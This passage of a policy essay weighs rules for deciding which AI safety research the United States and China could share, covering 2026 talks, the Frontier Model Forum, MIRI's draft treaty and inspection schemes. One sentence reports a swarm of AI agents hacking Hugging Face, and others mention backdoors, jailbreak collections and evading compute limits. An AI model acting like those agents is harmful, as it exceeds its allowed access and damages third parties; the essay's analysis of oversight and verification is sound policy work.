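The comparison with aviation only partly applies to rival states. Boeing and Airbus both have a reason to share safety information, because a crash can make passengers afraid to fly with anyone. But Boeing does not have to worry that Airbus will put the information to military use. A state might withhold a result that gives its rival almost no commercial advantage if it also gives the rival a small military one.

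When the group met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, it kept the phrase about competitive edge but changed some of the wording around it. The 2025 text emphasised developers' interest in sharing widely, whereas the 2026 text describes research on which they can collaborate with minimal downside. The 2026 summary also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property that was not in the corresponding 2025 passage. However, the 2026 text argues more firmly that all nations and companies should share some safety information, even if they regard each other as competitors.

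The exception is realistic, because no company would hand its most valuable methods to a competitor. But it could exclude much of the research that the criterion would otherwise cover. Labs treat many details of how they train their models as trade secrets, including details of how they make them behave well, and the owner of a method usually decides whether it is sensitive. If each lab could exempt whatever it liked, states would be left sharing mostly accident reports, risk thresholds and general advice. These are worth sharing, but many could simply be published.

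The list of contributors also changed. In 2025 the Americans included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several universities. Contributors from China came mainly from universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2026 people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and a think tank under China's industry ministry also took part. Neither list includes anyone from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, or anyone who listed a US federal agency as their employer. The 2025 contributors spoke only for themselves, so their agreement didn't bind their employers.

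### Talking without leaking

Scientists and policy experts from rival countries also hold smaller meetings called track II dialogues. The participants do not represent their governments, so they can explore ideas that officials would hesitate to raise. At one dialogue, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a promising area for joint research.

In 2024, Guest examined what people can discuss at these meetings without leaking sensitive information. This is difficult because participants can reveal sensitive information without describing a secret method. If a lab researcher asks detailed questions about an obscure technique, others learn that the lab may be interested in it, and Conjecture presumed such an interest to be hazardous. Suddenly refusing to discuss a topic can reveal just as much. Agreeing on an agenda beforehand should help, because participants can then decline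 a topic before anyone knows which part of it is sensitive.

### Official talks in 2026

Governments have less experience with such conversations. American and Chinese officials held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

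Distrust grew in the meantime. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Lim and Kok, the companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

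The accusation makes differential advance a practical worry for American officials. If they believe Chinese companies have copied American models through the models' public services, they will expect those companies to exploit shared research too. But distillation also weakens one argument for withholding safety papers, because keeping a paper private protects less of the lead if a competitor can learn a great deal by questioning a model. Chinese officials may see the accusation as another attempt to hold their country back. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Lim and Kok, said China regarded America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

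On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The negotiators did not discuss American restrictions on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

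Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced a formal agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Neither statement mentions joint research or the exchange of unpublished results.

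In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but the plan included no commitment to slow development. Safety testing is therefore on the American agenda, although China's public summary did not list it. The risk depends on how much the officials exchange. General advice on when and how to test would count as a protocol. Techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities would count as evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), thought cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

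A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant using it, or what should happen after a warning. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it is unclear whether such an event would qualify. Without a common definition of an incident, a government might mistake an accident for an attack. Bucknall and colleagues included such a definition among their proposed protocols, and it would require sharing very little sensitive information.

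Even a well-designed channel may go unused. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same dangers, not to trust each other's long-term intentions. Sharing research would require more trust, because a rival may be able to use a method for years but a warning for only a few days.

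The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but the governments had not announced a date by November 17. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, still divided over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). By early December, no outcome of the November round seems to have become public.

The companies that hold much of the unpublished research are also largely missing from these arrangements. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, made this point to Lim and Kok about the alert system. It applies even more to research, because governments can describe how they think developers should test a model but can't share a lab's private results unless the lab has given them those results.

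## Could any of these tests serve as a criterion for sharing between rival states?

American and Chinese officials plan to exchange practices for testing AI models, but neither government has published a rule for deciding which research results they may share. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, by Carnegie Endowment researcher Sheehan (2026), comes closest to offering one. It suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

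This applies the balance test to diplomacy. Sheehan did not explain how to measure either percentage, and acknowledged that in some areas testing for a capability is hard to separate from building it. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

### What a sharing criterion must do

A sharing criterion is a rule that two rival states could both use to decide which research to share with each other. Nobody seems to have published a list of requirements for such a rule, so the five here are proposals based on difficulties that labs, nonprofits and diplomats have already met.

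1. The rule should mean the same to both sides, or each will accuse the other of cheating when they have only read it differently. Agreeing on words takes time. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.
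2. Officials should be able to apply it without showing the research to the rival. Once the rival has seen a method, it is too late to decide against sharing it.
3. It should cover differential advance as well as spillover, because a government that is ahead will not accept a rule that ignores its lead.
4. It should resist self-serving labels. A state that wants to keep a result can call it sensitive, and one that wants to obtain a result can call it safety research.
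5. It should give an answer in time. A warning about a flaw in a model is worth little after criminals have found the flaw.

Some of these requirements conflict. A rival that can't see the research can't check its label. Rival states will also often disagree about whether a result would shift the lead the wrong way, because one state's loss is the other's gain. Under a workable criterion, both states can consider the same question but must be free to answer it differently. A result should pass only if its owner is willing to share it and the rival is willing to accept it.

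Even the questions screeners ask can arouse suspicion. Jeannette Chu, formerly a senior American export control official in Beijing, valued dialogue partly because the United States could not otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can also read her views, so they will prefer a criterion they can apply without answering many questions.

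### How the four screens measure up

The verdicts in this table are judgements, and several are close.

| Requirement | Balance test | Internal lab review | Nondisclosure by default | Recorded exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means the same to both sides | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Works without showing the research to the rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if each side uses its own reviewers |
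| Covers who gains | No | Indirectly | Only by withholding nearly everything | No |
| Resists self-serving labels | A little | No | No | Partly |
| Answers in time | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

The balance test has two advantages for rival states. Its rules are public, and a lab can apply them at home to a method that nobody abroad has seen. But the test doesn't measure which state gains more. Suppose again that the leader's best system scores 100 and the follower's scores 90. A technique that raises capability by Sheehan's 2% leaves the lead almost unchanged, at 10.2 points, if it is new to both, but cuts the lead by 18%, to 8.2 points, if the leader already uses it. The technique would get the same mark on the balance test in both cases.

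The leader might still think this worthwhile because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. A technique that reliably prevented such a disaster would be well worth a slightly smaller lead. But most safety research offers much less, and its benefit depends on how the rival responds. If "25% safer" means a quarter fewer accidents per task, and the follower feels safe enough to use its system for 50% more tasks, accidents rise by 12.5% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125).

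Internal review at labs does worse on most counts. The criteria are private, so a rival could not apply them, and reviewers can mix concerns about hazard with commercial interest. But commercial interest partly makes up for the gap in the balance test. A method that would help a Chinese company catch up with OpenAI would usually narrow the American lead as well, and OpenAI's managers would notice this. However, they would be just as reluctant to help Google, and they might block a study that embarrassed the company even though sharing it would not harm the country.

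Nondisclosure by default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to share, and Conjecture's levels of access show how to share a result with named outsiders without giving it to everyone. States could use both, but they would still lack a test that both sides could apply once somebody has made a case for sharing. Adopting the default would change little, since rivals already keep unpublished research from each other, and nobody could exploit it with a misleading label. But that makes nondisclosure a starting position for negotiators more than a criterion.

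Publication with recorded exceptions has the fullest procedure, with a form, a date for reconsidering and a way to appeal, but it needs reviewers whom both sides trust. ECAISA's committee includes an independent expert, but Beijing may not trust an expert whom Washington trusts. The two governments could avoid this by running separate committees and exchanging only their logs. Each would then have to take the other's entries largely on trust, and even a short entry might reveal an idea hazard.

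### What six competing companies share

Rivals can agree in advance on which subjects they will share, instead of weighing the effects of each result. American AI companies already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. In testimony in June 2026, its executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

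- flaws in models, such as ways round their safeguards or corrupted training data;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

The agreement has no category for interpretability, training methods or alignment research in general. A company could presumably share such work if it concerned one of the listed risks, but nothing obliges it to share anything.

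In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could assist biological or cyber attacks. The Forum didn't report how much each company contributed or how often any of them held something back, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most useful findings.

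Still, this is the best available evidence that competitors can share unpublished safety information without measuring its effect on capabilities. The categories largely replace that measurement. For example, a collection of jailbreaks helps a competitor repair its model but does little to help it build a stronger one. Companies can also decide whether a finding fits a category without first describing it to each other.

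Rival states would find this harder. The six companies are all American, and the Forum's legal arrangements protect their intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. No court could give the American and Chinese governments similar protection against each other. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal frameworks even for sharing among companies in one country. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum but has not said whether these could include Chinese ones.

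The Forum may also help its members compete with China. A marketing blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. If so, American companies found it easier to share with each other partly because they had a common rival. The United States and China both face threats from criminals and accidents, but these may not be enough to make them share with each other.

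### The research rules in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's proposal for halting the development of superintelligence works the other way round, listing mainly what states must not share. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would restrict four kinds of research:

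- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cut the computing power it needs;
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading limits on computing power;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. A joint technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the technical body. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and states could not help others with it by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it.

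Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for such secrecy. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, unless a government commission released it. Congress had to loosen the law in 1954 because companies could not build a civilian nuclear industry without some of that information. A similar rule for AI would affect far more companies from the start.

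As a sharing criterion, MIRI's draft covers only half of the balance test, because it restricts research based on how much a result would advance capabilities or weaken verification, without weighing how much it would improve safety. The article on research has no exemption for alignment work, although the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations. The draft would therefore restrict an excellent safety technique that also dramatically reduced the cost of training, but allow a useless one that had no effect on capabilities.

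The draft also requires states to reveal what they are screening. Each country would have a representative in the division that reviews controlled research, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A lab that declared a controlled project could therefore be describing it to its foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan risks leaks and gives up America's technological lead, because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. States that had stopped racing might accept those terms too, but states still competing would have a strong reason not to declare anything.

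Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" would leave much to interpretation. The draft lets researchers ask the technical body where the boundaries lie but sets no deadline for an answer. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement, so nobody knows how its categories would work in practice.

### Three results under five rules

The rules are easiest to compare on specific results. The three here are invented:

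- a way to check whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one;
- an interpretability technique that finds signs of deception inside a model, and also lets engineers train models with 10% less computing power;
- a set of questions and answers for testing whether a model knows how to make biological weapons.

The table applies the four screens and a hypothetical fifth rule, under which the two governments share anything in an agreed list of permitted areas (verification, safety protocols and evaluations). It applies each rule as its designers wrote it or, for internal review, as labs seem to practise it.

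| Rule | Check on data centres | Interpretability technique | Test of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance test | Passes, though its safety benefit is hard to score | May pass the ordinary version; fails the strict one | Passes, because it doesn't change the model |
| Internal lab review | Withheld if it reveals too much about the lab's equipment | Withheld for its commercial value | Results released, questions withheld |
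| Nondisclosure by default | Released under MIRI's rule; outside Conjecture's policy | Secret | Shared with a few under MIRI's rule; outside Conjecture's policy |
| Recorded exceptions | Released, with details of sites redacted | Released | Available only to vetted outsiders |
| Simple list | Shared | Not shared | Shared in full |

Most of the rules would allow states to share the method for checking data centres, and this is probably right. Scher and colleagues propose that governments support joint research on such checks. They note that with 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could look for those connections. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that rivals could start by telling each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Inspectors would then know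 where to use the method, although a data centre's location may be more sensitive than the method.

None of the five rules would protect a state from the most serious danger, the hidden backdoor that Bucknall and colleagues warned of, because all five apply to what a state gives away, not to what it receives. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on an open design and building their own copies.

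The interpretability technique produces the sharpest disagreement, with answers ranging from secrecy to full publication. One way to judge it is to ask how much time it would save the follower. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a saving of 10% is worth

ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.096 years,

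or about five weeks of ordinary progress. This is a useful addition to the balance test because it expresses differential advance in a unit that officials understand. They can ask whether a better way to detect deception in Chinese models is worth five weeks of the American lead. If the follower had already found the same saving, sharing the technique would cost nothing.

Small concessions could still add up. Ten techniques that each saved 10% would together cut the computing power needed to about 35% of the original amount (0.9<sup>10</sup>), which is nearly a year's progress. A screener who judged each technique separately might approve all ten as minor. Governments could guard against this by keeping a running total of the savings and setting an annual limit, but they would need a reasonable estimate for every result, and such estimates are often wrong.

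The simple list is the worst criterion for deciding whether to share the test of weapons knowledge. Its "evaluations" category is so broad that it would allow the sharing of dangerous questions and answers along with harmless advice on how to run a test. The balance test has much the same flaw because it covers only capability spillover. Every additional copy of the answers could leak to someone who doesn't know them, even if the rival state's own laboratories already do. The choice of questions could also reveal which attacks the sharing country fears most.

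Two governments could divide their test results into parts and sort them by how widely each part can be shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme of this kind for tests of biological risk, which separates what companies should publish, what they should show only to trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives priority to studies of how much a model increases an attacker's abilities, and to practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Officials could exchange methods for running such studies and compare thresholds while each country wrote its own test questions.

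### A joint list with a test at home

Recent Chinese proposals also tend to name areas and activities. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian called for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, while Sun Chenghao wanted to start in less sensitive areas and develop risk classifications that many countries could accept.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, gives the most detailed list. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but no American frontier lab did. The paper proposes shared testing protocols, jointly developed benchmarks, and joint attempts to break models under controlled conditions. Countries would start by comparing methods and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. They would also explore technical checks, including chips that produce verifiable evidence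 about themselves and audits that don't expose private data.

This overlaps a good deal with American ideas. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges of research on assessing and reducing model risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that the United Nations introduce dialogue sorted by level and type of risk. Of these proposals, only Sheehan's seems to include a test for whether a particular result is safe to pass on.

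Sun also suggested that sharing open-source technology and foundational algorithms could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, but an American official worried about differential advance might see that as a threat. A list would therefore have to name narrow activities, such as "methods for measuring how much a model helps an attacker", rather than broad goods such as "algorithms" or "evaluations".

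Combining such a list with a balance test at home would avoid several of the problems with using either alone. The following procedure is a suggestion, which no government is known to have adopted:

1. The two governments agree on a narrow list of permitted activities.
2. The owner of a result checks that it fits the list, then estimates its effects on safety and capability and how much time it would save the rival.
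3. If the owner approves, it chooses which parts to share and who may see them.
4. Each government reports how many results on the list it shared and how many it refused, without describing them.

Under this procedure, the countries could share the check on data centres, and each would build its own copy. They could share the method for running the biological test, but not the questions. They couldn't share the interpretability technique, because it isn't on the list.

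The main weakness is that a cautious list would exclude interpretability, which may be among the most valuable kinds of safety research to share. The arrangement is better at stopping harmful exchanges than at bringing about useful ones. This bias is sensible at first, because a state can't take back what it has shared. But if the list never grew, the two countries would mostly exchange general advice.

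The two countries could allow exceptions by swapping results of similar value. If each shared a technique that saved the other five weeks, the lead would stay roughly the same. Such swaps would fit Bessent's hope, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". But Sheehan and the Brookings proposal both warn against turning safety talks into a negotiation. Sheehan particularly fears that China would offer to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls, then do it half-heartedly. Swapping research for research would avoid that problem, but it would give each side a reason to hold back its best safety results until it got something in return.

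Modest exchanges may be worthwhile even if the results are dull. The United States shared its locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, but RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that a lack of earlier contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. Officials who have spent years comparing test methods would know whom to call and be better prepared to decide whether to share a more valuable result.

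### Who would decide, and how would cheating come to light?

Labs understand their own research best, but officials are better placed to judge its military value. A national board could have lab researchers estimate the effects on safety and capabilities and officials judge what the rival would gain. It would also stop the most optimistic of several labs from deciding for the whole country, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The board would need to answer within days about an urgent flaw, so it could approve whole categories of warnings in advance.

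A joint board would be more even-handed but could easily deadlock. In MIRI's draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China decides by consensus, so neither country can be outvoted, but either can block a rule the other considers essential. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

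The easiest way to cheat would be to withhold useful results and say there was nothing to share. Totals of refusals would help a little, and governments could let a panel that both trusted inspect a random sample. If one refusal in five were unjustified and the panel could recognise it, a sample of ten would include at least one bad refusal with a probability of

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%.

If only one in twenty were unjustified, the figure would fall to 40%. The panel would not see anything a government left out of its log, so it would catch careless cheats more easily than determined ones.

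A state could also share a method that it had deliberately weakened. The recipient could detect this by reproducing the results on its own models before relying on them. It would be much harder to detect that a state had used a shared safety technique to build more powerful systems, because a technique leaves no trace when it is transferred.

MIRI's draft shows how much inspection might be necessary to catch that. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and check that its code used only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would normally be illegal. Investigators could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000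 technical staff.

Under their inspection rules, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the council agreed to the inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. Their intelligence agencies would keep watching, and a refusal would look suspicious, but neither the surveillance nor the suspicion would give inspectors access to the code.

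Governments that are still racing each other are unlikely to accept even this much inspection. For now, the owner of a result should assume that a rival will use it in whatever way helps the rival most, and share it only if doing so would still be worthwhile.
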